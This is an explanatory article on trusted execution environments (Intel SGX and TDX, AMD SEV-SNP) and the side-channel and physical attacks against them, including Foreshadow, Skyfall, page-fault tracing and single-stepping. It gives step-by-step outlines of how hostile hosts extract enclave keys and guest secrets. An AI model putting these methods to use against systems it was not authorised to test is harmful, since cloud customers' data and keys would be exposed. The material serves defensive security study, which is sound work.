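# Side-channel and physical attacks on trusted execution environments

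## What trusted execution environments promise and how they work

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program or virtual machine from the rest of the computer, including the operating system, and from the people who run the computer. Intel offers Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which appeared in 2015, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which it announced in 2021. AMD offers Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), the third generation of a technology it began to offer in 2017. All three are available on commercial server processors, and cloud companies rent out machines that have them.

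TEEs are meant to keep data secret while it is processed on somebody else's computer. Encryption protects data on a disk or a network cable, but a processor normally has to compute on the plain data. While it does, the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, can ordinarily read all of a customer's memory and registers. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on SEV-SNP in the *Communications of the ACM*, lists three ways data can then leak, often without trace: a bug in the provider's software, a malicious insider, or a stray crash dump. Some cryptographic schemes can compute on encrypted data, but they are still too slow for general use. Computation in a TEE runs at nearly full speed, but the customer has to trust a chip maker instead of a cloud company.

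### The threat model

The attacker in this setting controls the machine's software, down to its lowest layers. For TDX, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a review that Google carried out with Intel, treats the hypervisor, the operating system, the BIOS that starts the machine, and every other virtual machine on the host as potentially hostile. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a hostile hypervisor can read and write host memory, choose which physical memory each address in the virtual machine maps to, pause and snapshot that machine, inject interrupts into it, and control its devices. The hardware has to protect the customer's secrets despite all this, but it does not have to keep the customer's program running, since whoever controls the machine's power can always stop it.

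The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For SEV-SNP, it consists of AMD's silicon, its firmware, its handling of signing keys, and whatever software the customer places inside the protected virtual machine. For TDX, *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) lists the processor, plus several software modules and a few SGX enclaves that Intel signs. Intel publishes source code for the main modules, but customers must trust that the signed binary matches the source. The TCB is smaller than a cloud provider's whole software stack, but it is not small. Version 1.5 of TDX's central module added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0. Swidowski and colleagues found a flaw in the 1.5 code that let a hypervisor completely compromise a protected virtual machine. Intel has since fixed the flaw.

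Memory encryption is meant partly to protect data if someone steals a memory module. However, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, treats attacks with an interposer (a circuit board between processor and memory module) as out of scope, and Asad and colleagues also place them outside SEV-SNP's threat model. The cloud company that owns the building usually runs the hypervisor too, so the customer relies on it to keep the hardware physically secure while not trusting it as the hypervisor's operator.

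### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

SGX protects part of a single program. The developer splits the program into an ordinary part and an enclave, a protected region that the ordinary part can enter only at points fixed in advance. If an interrupt arrives while enclave code is running, the processor saves the registers in protected memory before it passes control to the operating system.

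All enclave memory lies in a range that the machine reserves at boot. Data in the processor's caches are unencrypted, so the processor protects them with access checks. Software outside the enclave cannot write to the range, and its reads return a fixed value. The operating system still manages the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical ones. The processor therefore keeps its own record of which enclave owns each page, at what address the page should appear and what the enclave may do with it. An access that does not match this record causes a fault.

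Splitting a program this way takes work, and it suits small, critical pieces of code better than large applications. TDX and SEV-SNP instead protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Customers can move existing software into this confidential virtual machine (CVM) with few changes, but that software's bugs also end up inside the boundary.

Address translation for a virtual machine takes two steps. The guest's page tables turn a program address into a "guest physical" address, and a second set of tables turns that into a real location in memory. On a conventional server, the hypervisor controls the second set and could use it to substitute a different page, even if it cannot decrypt the original.

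Intel limits the hypervisor's control over the second set of tables. The TDX module, which is software that Intel signs, runs in its own processor mode between the hypervisor and the CVMs, which Intel calls trust domains. The hypervisor directly edits each trust domain's table for memory shared with the outside. The TDX module keeps a separate table for private memory in encrypted memory. The hypervisor can change this table only by calling the module, which does not assign one private page to two trust domains. As a further barrier, the memory hardware stores one ownership bit for every 64-byte block, in spare space that server memory reserves for error correction. Outside software that reads a trust domain's block gets a fixed value. If it writes to the block, the trust domain's next access to that block triggers a fatal exception.

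AMD leaves the second set of tables with the hypervisor and checks the resulting address translations. The Platform Security Processor (PSP), which AMD now calls the AMD Secure Processor, is a small ARM core on the same die as the main cores. It starts before them, generates an encryption key for each CVM and supervises the launch. While the CVM runs, the CPU consults the Reverse Map Table (RMP) at the end of address translation. The RMP has a 16-byte entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory, which records who owns the page and the guest address where it belongs.

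Suppose a guest has stored a secret at guest address A, which maps to physical page X, and the hypervisor tries to make the guest read page Y instead. The hypervisor can assign Y to the guest at address A, but the instruction that does this always clears a "validated" mark that only the guest can set. When the guest next reads A, the processor raises an exception because the mark is missing. Because the guest has already validated A, its software can infer that somebody has moved the page. It should then stop, since validating A again would defeat the protection.

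The RMP stops a hypervisor from writing to a CVM's memory but lets it read the ciphertext. Intel's designs block both reads and writes. AMD later added ciphertext hiding, an optional feature on its Zen 5 chips that stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. More broadly, *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) contrasts Intel's central firmware monitor with AMD's enforcement, which is spread through the hardware. AMD's scheme also depends on the PSP's firmware.

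### Memory encryption

Access checks inside the chip do nothing against someone who reads the memory modules directly. For that reason an encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts every 16-byte block on its way out of the processor and decrypts it on its way back. Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all use the same basic form:

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is the plaintext block, C the ciphertext, E the AES cipher under a secret key, and ⊕ the bitwise exclusive-or. T, the "tweak", comes from the block's physical address. Cryptographers call this form XEX, for xor-encrypt-xor. AES-XTS is the standardised version. *XTS mode revisited* (2025) explains that it differs mainly in using a second key to compute the tweak. Intel uses XTS. AMD used XEX with 128-bit keys on the first SEV-SNP chips and XTS with 256-bit keys on the next generation.

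For AMD's XEX engine, Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, gives the tweak for a physical address p as

T(p) = p₄·t₄ ⊕ p₅·t₅ ⊕ p₆·t₆ ⊕ …

where pᵢ is bit i of the address and each tᵢ is a 16-byte constant. The four lowest bits drop out because they only select a byte within the block. On the earliest chips the constants were fixed and guessable; from the second generation of AMD's EPYC server processors onward, the chip draws new random ones at each boot.

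If a program writes the value 7 to address A, then 9, then 7 again, both writes of 7 produce the same ciphertext. P is the same for both, T is the same because the address has not changed, and the key stays the same for as long as the virtual machine runs. At another address T differs, so the same 7 produces an unrelated ciphertext. This is called deterministic encryption because the same data at the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext.

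A single snapshot of encrypted memory reveals almost nothing, but repeated reads of one address reveal when its content changes and when an earlier value returns. An attacker who already knows what some of the ciphertexts stand for can recognise those values when they recur.

The early version of SGX for desktop and laptop processors, often called client SGX, did not have this weakness. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) writes its scheme as

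C = P ⊕ E(address ‖ version)

with ‖ for joining two numbers end to end. The version number rises with every write, so a second 7 at address A looks nothing like the first.

### Integrity, freshness and the move to servers

Confidentiality is one of three properties that memory protection can offer. Take a program that keeps an account balance in memory:

- **Confidentiality:** someone who copies the contents of the memory chip cannot learn the balance.
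- **Integrity:** if someone flips a few bits of the stored ciphertext, the processor detects it and does not compute with a garbled balance.
- **Freshness:** if someone records the ciphertext while the balance is 500, waits until the owner has spent the money and then writes the recording back, the processor detects that as well.

AES-XTS provides only confidentiality. It turns 16 bytes into 16 bytes, and every possible ciphertext decrypts to something, so there is no redundancy the processor could use to detect a forgery. A message authentication code (MAC), a short checksum that depends on a secret key, adds integrity but not freshness, because an attacker can put back old data with its old MAC and the pair is still valid. The chip can ensure freshness only if it holds a record of the current state that the attacker cannot revert.

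Client SGX kept such a record by storing a MAC and a version counter for each block, and building a tree of checksums over them whose root stayed inside the processor. An old block would not match its current counter, an old counter would not match the tree, and the attacker could not change the root. This protection added heavy overhead. By Wilke's account, the extra data took up roughly a quarter of the memory, and each access required checking or updating a path through the tree. Wilke puts the limit on protected memory at 256 megabytes, shared among all enclaves on the machine, while the survey *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) puts it at 128.

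These limits were far too tight for cloud customers, who had begun to pack whole applications into enclaves. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel engineers that the company first published in 2021, describes the options. More counter storage on the chip would increase the protected memory only in proportion. Another level of the tree would multiply it by eight but add another fetch to memory accesses that were already slow. Intel removed the tree from server SGX, which came out in 2021 and allows up to 512 gigabytes of protected memory per processor socket, or about a terabyte on a two-socket machine.

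Johnson and colleagues write that server SGX provides confidentiality, integrity and replay protection against attackers who use only software. Against attackers who use hardware, it loses integrity and replay protection. A footnote adds that encryption protects confidentiality only when the adversary sees the ciphertext once and "not while the system is changing the data". Intel's engineers therefore published this weakness of deterministic encryption in the year the product appeared.

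The integrity tree had also guarded against aliasing, in which a second address leads to the same physical memory cell and lets outside software bypass the check on the enclave range. The tree would have exposed any change made this way. Without the tree, server SGX marks each block that enclave code writes with a bit in the error-correction storage, and trusted firmware checks at boot that no two addresses inside the protected range lead to the same cell.

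TDX and SEV-SNP made much the same trade:

| Design | Protects | Integrity by cryptography | Freshness against physical replay | Protected memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client SGX | Part of a program | Yes | Yes | 128 or 256 MB |
| Server SGX | Part of a program | No | No | Up to 512 GB per socket |
| TDX | Virtual machine | Optional 28-bit MAC | No | No set limit |
| SEV-SNP | Virtual machine | No | No | No set limit |

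A random guess at TDX's 28-bit MAC succeeds about once in 268 million tries, and a failed check permanently disables the memory location, so guessing is a poor strategy. The MAC doesn't prevent replay, however, because it is stored in the same memory as the data it covers, and an attacker can restore old copies of both together. Cheng and colleagues state that TDX has no defence against physical attacks that roll memory back.

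The word "integrity" in vendors' documents therefore has to be read carefully. AMD promises that a guest reading a private page gets the value it last wrote or an exception. This depends on the RMP stopping software from altering the ciphertext. If anything altered the ciphertext without passing through the RMP check, the processor would decrypt the result without detecting the change. In the white paper introducing SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) asked readers to take each description as "a goal that AMD strived to achieve" and not as a guarantee.

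### Remote attestation

A remote customer cannot see whether the provider has enabled any of these protections. Remote attestation addresses this by having the hardware sign a statement of which software is running and on what platform version.

At launch, the customer gives the host the initial software image unencrypted, so the image must contain no secrets. As the host loads it, the hardware or its trusted firmware computes a hash called the launch measurement. On SEV-SNP, the PSP applies SHA-384 for each page to a record that contains the previous result, a hash of the page's contents, the address, the page type and the access permissions. Changing a single byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the final value. The measurement does not cover anything the machine loads after booting, such as programs from a disk, unless the measured software checks it.

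Once the virtual machine is running, the customer sends it a random number. Software inside generates a new key pair and requests a report. On SEV-SNP, the report contains the launch measurement, the firmware versions and 64 bytes that the guest supplies, typically a hash of its new public key and the customer's number. The customer can use the number to check that the report is new, and the key to open an encrypted connection that ends inside this virtual machine.

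The report is only as trustworthy as its signature. On AMD processors, the PSP signs the report with the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK), which it derives from secrets fused into that chip and the firmware's version numbers. Updating the firmware therefore changes the VCEK, and the derivation is designed so that nobody can compute one version's key from another's. An intermediate AMD key certifies the VCEK, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate key.

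Intel's chain is longer and runs through SGX even when the customer uses TDX:

1. The TDX module produces a report that only software on the same machine can check.
2. The quoting enclave, an SGX enclave that Intel wrote, checks this report and signs it with the attestation key. The signed version is called a quote.
3. A second Intel enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, has already certified that attestation key with the machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK).
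4. Intel has issued a certificate for the PCK, which leads back to Intel's own root.

On a single-processor machine, the PCK comes from a key in the chip's fuses. Servers with several processors generate shared platform keys at first setup, and Intel's registration service checks the combination of processors before it issues a certificate. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX hold the attestation key in main memory, where deterministic encryption protects it. Outsiders therefore have no more reason to trust TDX than SGX on the same platform. AMD's signing takes place inside the PSP.

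The customer, or a service acting for the customer, then verifies the report. The verifier checks the certificates against a stored copy of the vendor's root certificate, confirms that the vendor has revoked none of them, and checks the signature. These checks prove only that the report came from a genuine chip. The verifier must also compare the launch measurement with the value it expects, which requires a build process that produces exactly the same bytes each time. It must confirm that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the random number is the right one. If every check passes, the verifier sends the virtual machine a secret over the encrypted connection, commonly the key to an encrypted disk that holds the data to be processed.

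Attestation identifies software but does not establish that it is safe, so an image with a back door still gets a valid report, with a measurement that includes the back door. The report describes the state at launch and does not reflect a later break-in. Sakurai stresses that standard attestation also does not establish which organisation holds the machine. A genuine, fully patched processor on an attacker's own workbench can therefore pass all of these checks.

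## Leaking enclave data through speculative execution

The data of an enclave or a confidential virtual machine is unencrypted inside the processor, where only access checks protect it. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly found ways around those checks without attacking the encryption. Most of these attacks exploit instructions that the processor starts and then discards.

### How discarded work leaves a trace

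The simplest processors run instructions strictly in program order. *Beyond the Noise* (Schwarz, 2023) notes that when an instruction needs data that are not in the cache, every later instruction has to wait. The level-1 cache, a small store next to each core, delivers data in a few clock cycles, while main memory takes a few hundred. Modern processors use that time to run later instructions whose inputs are already available, which is called out-of-order execution. In speculative execution, they also run instructions that the program may not need, for example by predicting which way a branch will go before the value that decides it has arrived.

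Sometimes the prediction is wrong, or an earlier instruction turns out to be forbidden. The processor then discards the work of the later instructions and restores the registers, so the program's results are the same as if those instructions had never run. But it does not restore the cache. Anything that a discarded instruction fetched from memory stays in the cache, and the next read of it will be fast.

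The Flush+Reload technique uses that difference in speed to recover data. The attacker sets up an array of 256 slots, one for each possible value of a byte, and removes them all from the cache. Instructions that the processor will later discard read a secret byte and then access the slot with that number. If the byte is 83, this loads slot 83 into the cache. The byte disappears from the registers, but slot 83 stays in the cache, so the attacker can time a read of every slot and see that slot 83 responds much faster than the rest.

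Meltdown, published in January 2018, used this method to read the operating system's memory from an ordinary program. Vulnerable processors raised the fault for a forbidden read only when the read was due to become final, and until then later instructions could compute with the forbidden value. Meltdown did not work on SGX. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) explains that reading an enclave from outside causes no fault. The processor substitutes a dummy value, even for instructions whose results it later discards.

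### Foreshadow

Two teams independently found a way past the dummy value. According to Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow*, the group at KU Leuven told Intel on 3 January 2018, and a second group, from the Technion, Michigan, Adelaide and the Australian research agency CSIRO, did so on 23 January. They published together that August. The attack recovers one byte at a time:

1. The attacker gets the enclave's data into the level-1 cache. A running enclave does this by itself, but a hostile operating system has an easier way. SGX lets the operating system move encrypted enclave pages out of the scarce protected memory and back again. When a page comes back, the processor decrypts it and places all of it in the level-1 cache, so the enclave does not have to run at all.
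2. The attacker marks the page as "not present" in the page tables, which SGX leaves under the operating system's control.
3. The attacker's program reads from the page. Address translation fails, and the processor prepares to raise a fault. The check that would have substituted the dummy value applies only after a successful translation, so it never takes effect. Meanwhile the circuit that performs the read still takes the physical address from the invalid table entry, finds matching data in the level-1 cache and passes the enclave's plaintext to the instructions that follow.
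4. Those instructions touch one of the 256 slots before the processor discards them. The attacker catches the fault, times the slots and reads off the byte.

By repeating the attack, the teams could copy an enclave's entire memory. They could also capture the enclave's registers at any point in its execution by combining the attack with single-stepping, which interrupts an enclave after each instruction. Client SGX's tree of checksums did not prevent this, because the attack took the data from inside the processor, after decryption.

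Earlier speculative attacks on SGX needed a suitable flaw in the enclave's own code, which a careful developer could in theory remove. Foreshadow worked without such a flaw and without any knowledge of the code. Van Bulck and colleagues also ran the basic version from an ordinary program with no special privileges, even though SGX was designed to withstand much more privileged attackers.

The researchers' most important target was Intel's quoting enclave, which signs attestations. This enclave keeps its attestation key on disk, encrypted under a "sealing" key that only it can obtain from the processor. The researchers read the sealing key out of the enclave's memory, decrypted the attestation key, and signed attestations that code was running in a genuine enclave when it was running outside SGX under their control. Intel's own attestation service accepted the forgeries. The attack worked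 even though specialists had written the quoting enclave to erase sensitive data as soon as possible. Because SGX's signatures at the time deliberately concealed which machine had made them, one stolen key cast doubt on every machine's attestations.

Intel named the flaw "L1 Terminal Fault" and found two related variants while investigating it. One let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory, and the other let a virtual machine read data belonging to the hypervisor or to other customers. The standard fix for Meltdown, which removes the operating system's memory from a program's page tables, does not stop Foreshadow, because Foreshadow works on pages whose entries are already invalid.

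Intel patched SGX with new microcode, the updatable low-level code that carries out a processor's more complex operations. The update makes the processor empty its level-1 cache whenever it leaves an enclave. Intel also issued new attestation keys to patched machines. Many Intel cores run two threads at once, and both share the level-1 cache, so an attacker on the second thread could still read data while the enclave was running. Intel therefore made attestations show whether this sharing was switched on, so that customers could refuse machines that had it on. Intel fixed the flaw in hardware in later processors.

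In *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025) ran automated tests on six Intel and AMD processors and confirmed that the cache flush Intel recommends stops the Foreshadow leak. Another cache-emptying instruction, which Intel does not recommend for this purpose, did not stop the leak, and only testing could have reliably shown the difference.

### Intel's later leaks

Emptying the level-1 cache clears only one of the many places in a processor where data linger. Over the next five years, researchers investigated several others.

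A family of attacks that Intel calls microarchitectural data sampling appeared in May 2019. They target the small buffers that hold data in transit between the core and the caches. *ZombieLoad* (Schwarz, Lipp and colleagues, 2019) attacked the fill buffer, which holds data arriving at the level-1 cache. When the processor has to repeat a read, the first attempt may briefly return whatever an earlier operation left in that buffer, whether it came from the same thread or from the other thread on the core. Unlike in Foreshadow, the attacker cannot choose an address and must instead sample the data passing through the buffer, then pick out the useful parts. The attack reached SGX enclaves as well as ordinary programs and virtual machines. Intel's microcode update changed an existing instruction so that it also overwrites the buffers, and made the processor overwrite them whenever it leaves an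 enclave. Customers who wanted full protection also had to stop sharing cores between threads.

CacheOut, disclosed in January 2020, got around that repair. On the affected chips, data evicted from the level-1 cache to make room passed through the fill buffer. An attacker could wait until the processor had overwritten the buffer, force chosen data out of the cache, and read them from the buffer. The attacker could also largely choose which data to read, which ZombieLoad did not allow. SGAxe, published in June 2020 by members of the same team, used CacheOut to extract attestation keys from the quoting enclave on a fully patched machine. Intel fixed the leak with a microcode update and replaced the attestation keys again.

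ÆPIC Leak (August 2022) exposed enclave data without speculative execution. Software can read the registers of each core's interrupt controller as if they were memory. On several generations of Intel chips, reading undefined parts of that address range returned stale data from the queue between the second- and third-level caches. Because the read returned this data directly, the attacker did not need to measure timing. Access to the controller requires administrator rights, which limits the harm to conventional systems, but SGX is supposed to withstand an attacker with those rights. The researchers again extracted sealing and attestation keys. Intel supplied new microcode and updated the software kit developers use to build enclaves.

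Downfall followed in August 2023. It exploits "gather", an instruction that collects values scattered across memory into one wide register. On affected chips, gather could speculatively pass on stale data from an internal buffer shared by many other memory operations, including copying and encryption. The affected chips included Ice Lake, the generation that introduced server SGX and that Intel had described as resistant to the earlier leaks. Overwriting the buffers exploited in earlier attacks did not prevent this leak. Intel's microcode update stops gather from passing on speculative results, which Intel estimated could slow some workloads by as much as half.

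### Transient Scheduler Attacks

AMD processors avoided most of these problems and were not vulnerable to Foreshadow, but AMD's own cache way predictor turned out to leak information.

A level-1 cache is divided into sets, and each set has several "ways", or places to store a block of data. Part of an address determines the set. To find the right way, a processor would normally compare the full physical address against every way in the set, which uses power and has to wait for address translation. AMD processors instead store a microtag, a short hash of the address, with each block. The processor hashes the address it wants, immediately starts reading from the way with a matching microtag, and does the full comparison slightly later. Because the hash is short, two different addresses can have the same microtag.

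Six researchers first attacked this predictor in 2020. According to The Register's *AMD, boffins clash over chip data-leak claims* (2020), they reverse-engineered it and reported that AMD processors sold between 2011 and 2019 could leak data from the operating system's kernel. AMD disputed the finding.

Oleksenko and colleagues found a more serious problem in their tests and reported it to AMD in June 2024. On a Zen 4 chip, one virtual machine could infer any bit in another's memory if the victim had used it recently and it was still in the cache. The attacker reads from the same virtual address as the victim's data, but mapped to a different physical address. The victim's value then affects how long the attacker's next few operations take. The researchers did not know the cause.

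AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) describes "false completion", which can occur when a read matches a microtag but the data belong to another address. The processor forwards the wrong data to dependent instructions before it detects the mismatch, and then repeats the read. AMD's design prevents the method used in Foreshadow, because instructions that receive the wrong data cannot use them to fetch anything into the cache. But the wrong data still alter the timing of other instructions, which an attacker can measure. A second variant leaks data from the queue of pending writes.

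AMD judged the attack hard to carry out reliably, because the conditions for it pass quickly and the attacker usually has to trigger the victim many times. These obstacles give a CVM little protection, because the hypervisor controls when the machine runs and can interrupt and resume it repeatedly. AMD acknowledged that a malicious hypervisor might infer data from an SEV-SNP guest, and in July 2025 it released microcode for its Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips. Ordinary systems also needed updated operating systems and hypervisors, which have to call the clearing instruction at the right moments. For SEV-SNP guests, the microcode automatically blocks the attack from the hypervisor, and AMD told customers to check the attestation report to confirm that the host had loaded it.

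### Skyfall

In the week of 13 November 2026, a team from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed an attack that the 2025 patches did not stop. The team's account, *SKYFALL*, starts from the discovery that the processor also computes microtags for physical addresses, when privileged instructions use them, and for memory internal to the processor. Everyone had previously treated the microtag as a hash of only virtual addresses, the kind that programs use.

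Some of the most sensitive data on the chip never have a virtual address that an attacker could use. When a CVM stops running, the processor saves its registers to encrypted memory, and when the CVM resumes, the processor reads them back by physical address. The plaintext then sits in the level-1 cache under a microtag derived from that physical address. An attacker who picks a virtual address with a colliding microtag can make the way predictor select the block that holds the secret. The attacker's address maps to different memory, and the processor soon detects the mismatch, but by then a false completion has occurred and its timing carries information.

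AMD's 2025 microcode should have cleared such leftovers before the hypervisor regained control, but the team found a path on which it did not. A hypervisor can deliberately make a CVM's entry fail. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that by the time this happens, the processor has already cached part of the CVM's saved state. The processor then returns to the hypervisor without the usual clean-up, and the hypervisor can read the cached state through the false-completion channel. The CVM does not have to execute any instructions during the failed entry, much as Foreshadow could read an enclave that was not running.

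The team used this method to recover a CVM's saved register values and a disk-encryption key. The key is among the most valuable things a hypervisor could find in a register, because the host can use it to decrypt the customer's disk.

The researchers made the test easier by altering the guest's kernel to pause while the disk key was in registers, where it stays only briefly. A real host could not do this undetected to a customer whose launch measurement covers the kernel. The researchers say a hypervisor could instead use SEV-Step, an existing single-stepping tool, to advance an unmodified guest until the key reaches the registers. This is plausible, since other attacks already rely on such stepping. The test showed that the registers leak, but it did not address the harder problem of timing the attack without altering the guest.

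Skyfall can also read a CVM's memory, but only within narrow limits, whereas Foreshadow can copy an entire enclave. Skyfall mainly leaks data that passes through the registers, which includes keys when a program encrypts or signs. Large amounts of data that mostly stay in memory are less exposed, unless a stolen key gives access to another copy.

Outside SEV-SNP, the same method exposed the memory of System Management Mode, a privileged mode that firmware uses and hides from the operating system, and the decrypted text of AMD's microcode patches. AMD distributes these patches encrypted, so reading them would give outsiders a rare chance to examine what a security fix does.

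AMD assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-40671. The Hacker News dates the microcode fix to 12 August 2026, three months before the attack was published. AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware containing the fix in November, with fixes for embedded chips to follow. Because customers get the update from their server's manufacturer, the attack was described publicly before some of them could install the fix.

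### Why these leaks return and why microcode can usually fix them

Intel's and AMD's manuals define what each instruction does to registers and memory, and the guarantees of isolation between programs, virtual machines and enclaves cover only those effects. The definitions don't cover caches, buffers and predictors, so engineers can redesign them for speed with each generation. All the software on a core shares these structures, so each new optimization creates another place where one program's data may remain when another program runs. The buffer that Downfall exploits and AMD's microtags are both examples, and outsiders had little documentation from which to foresee the problem.

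Fixes have also tended to block the published attack rather than address the underlying weakness. CacheOut found a new route into a buffer that Intel had recently started overwriting, and Skyfall found an exit that AMD's clean-up had missed. According to Oleksenko and colleagues, fixes are usually tested by confirming that the demonstration attack no longer works, or are only reasoned about on paper. They reproduced six known flaws in earlier patches. Their tests also contradicted AMD's statement that its chips were immune to one class of leak, in which a program speculatively reads privileged registers. AMD does not plan to fix the two instances they found, because the registers involved hold nothing secret.

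New flaws also keep appearing in ordinary systems. In *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, Kovacs (2026) reported in September on an attack against the compilers that browsers and operating systems use to generate code at run time. According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), three more flaws in AMD's Zen 5 server chips came to light in November. Neither report describes a TEE being broken, but TEEs run on the same cores and share their behavior.

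Microcode can usually fix a leak because most leaks depend on data left behind when control passes from the victim to the attacker. Microcode carries out much of that handover, including exits from enclaves and CVMs, so the vendor can add a step that clears the data. If a single instruction is at fault, as with gather, the vendor can change how it behaves. Microcode can also clear the data without the hypervisor's cooperation, which matters for a TEE because the hypervisor is the suspected attacker and a customer cannot rely on it to run a clearing instruction. The customer can check the attestation report to see whether the host has loaded the right microcode version.

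Clearing data when an enclave exits does not protect an enclave that is running on the same core as the attacker at the same time. Some fixes also slow execution considerably, and keys leaked before a patch remain compromised.

Systematic testing before a chip goes on sale could catch more of these flaws. Oleksenko and colleagues ran almost 30 million random programs over 88 machine-days, which is little time by the standards of processor design. In repeat runs, their tool found 85% of the leaks within an hour. But the tests checked only for leaks from host to guest, between guests, from kernel to program and between programs. In a conventional cloud the hypervisor is allowed to read all of a guest's data, and the tests did not check for leaks from guest to hypervisor, the direction in which Skyfall leaks data.

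## Inferring secrets from interrupts, counters and ciphertext

A hostile host can learn secrets from a CVM without reading any plaintext. The host still controls when the guest runs, on which core, at what clock speed and in which physical memory, because a cloud provider needs that control to share one machine among several customers. Each of these controls reveals something about what the guest is doing.

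### Page-fault tracing

A page fault occurs when a program tries to use a page of memory that the page tables do not allow it to use. The processor stops the program and reports the page to the system software, which normally uses such faults to manage memory. In 2015, researchers showed that an operating system could deliberately trigger page faults to spy on an SGX enclave. *Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, describes one of their examples, in which a program greets men and women with different functions that lie on different pages. If the operating system blocks both pages, the one that faults reveals the user's sex. The researchers used longer sequences of faults to reconstruct whole text documents and images.

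The method applies directly to SEV-SNP, where the hypervisor keeps the second set of page tables. *CounterSEVeillance*, by Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, describes the attack. The hypervisor first marks every guest page as absent and records each access. This is very slow, but it lets the attacker recognise the software and find the pages that matter. The hypervisor can then block execution on just one of those pages, so the guest runs at full speed until it reaches the code of interest.

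On TDX, the hypervisor cannot edit the table for private memory. But it must still reclaim and rearrange memory, so Intel gives it one command to block a range of guest addresses and another to unblock it. *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, uses these commands to rebuild the attack. The hypervisor blocks a region, notes the page on which the guest faults, unblocks only that page and resumes the guest. Cache timing then narrows the location of each access from 4 kilobytes to 64 bytes.

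The team used this to recover users' prompts to a language model inside a CVM. Before a model processes text, software on the CPU splits it into tokens by looking up pieces of it in a table, so the addresses the software reads depend on the text. The prompts, each recovered from a single trace, had an average similarity score to the originals of 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3.

The time between two faults also reveals information. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) describes an attack on TDX that measures how long the guest stays on each page. Intel told the researchers that the attack required no further action. For SGX, Intel and academic researchers introduced a partial defence, AEX-Notify, in 2023. It lets an enclave run its own handler after an interruption, and the handler can stop the program or reload sensitive pages before continuing. Flashbots called on Intel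 to give TDX an equivalent.

### Single-stepping

A page can hold a thousand instructions, and a page trace does not show which of them ran. To see inside a page, the host sets the timer in the core's interrupt controller to fire just after the guest resumes, so that the guest completes one instruction before control returns to the host. By repeating this, the host can step through a program one instruction at a time and take a measurement after each one. Researchers built public toolkits for this, first SGX-Step for SGX and later SEV-Step for SEV-SNP.

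The timer sometimes fires too early, in which case no instruction completes and the host tries again. If it fires too late, several instructions run and the trace becomes coarser. The host can reduce these errors by fixing the clock speed and reserving a whole core for the guest. In their tests on SEV-SNP, Gast and colleagues found that only 0.02% of steps covered more than one instruction.

An instruction count alone can reveal a secret. For example, if a program runs twelve instructions between two page faults when a key bit is 1 and ten when it is 0, an attacker who has a copy of the program can infer the bit from the count.

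### The contest over stepping on TDX

After single-stepping attacks on SGX, Intel built a countermeasure into the TDX module, which receives control before the hypervisor whenever an interrupt stops a guest. The module treats the interruption as harmless if the guest has clearly advanced by at least two instructions, or if at least 4,096 ticks of the processor's timestamp counter have passed since the guest started. Otherwise it switches to a prevention mode, in which it blocks all interrupts and runs the guest for a random number of further instructions, between 1 and 32, before returning control to the hypervisor. This hides the guest's exact progress from the hypervisor.

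*TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) defeated the check on elapsed time. The hypervisor can slow the core, but the timestamp counter still ticks at a constant rate. When a 2,800 MHz core was slowed to 800 MHz, entering the guest, running one instruction and leaving again took more than 4,096 ticks, so the module classed every step as harmless. The trace contained no undetected errors across 1.26 million instructions.

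A second attack, StumbleStepping, works even when the module detects the stepping. In prevention mode, the module runs the guest one instruction at a time and reads the same data structure in memory on each entry. The hypervisor cannot decrypt that structure, but it can count the reads from another core using cache timing. The count reveals how many instructions the guest executed, which the random delay was supposed to hide. StumbleStepping is weaker than true single-stepping because the attacker cannot pause the guest after each instruction.

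The researchers used both methods to steal keys for ECDSA, a common signature scheme. To sign a message with hash h, ECDSA picks a fresh random number k, the nonce, and publishes two numbers, r and s, where

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

Here d is the private key and n is a public constant of the chosen curve. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to compute d. An attacker who learns only a few bits of k for each of many signatures can also compute d, but this takes more mathematics.

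OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two widely used cryptographic libraries, generated k by drawing a random number longer than n and reducing it modulo n. The division started with an estimate and corrected it in a short loop, and the number of passes depended on the top bits of k. Earlier researchers had noticed this leak and dismissed it as negligible. The size of the leak depends on the curve. On the 160-bit curve secp160r1, one outcome reveals 15 bits of k, but it occurs in only about one signature in 70,000. The attack therefore suits servers that sign constantly, and only on certain curves.

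The maintainers of both libraries fixed their code. Intel corrected the timing check in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module but declined to fix StumbleStepping. Intel referred developers to its guidance on writing programs whose control flow does not depend on secrets, according to the *TDXdown* project page.

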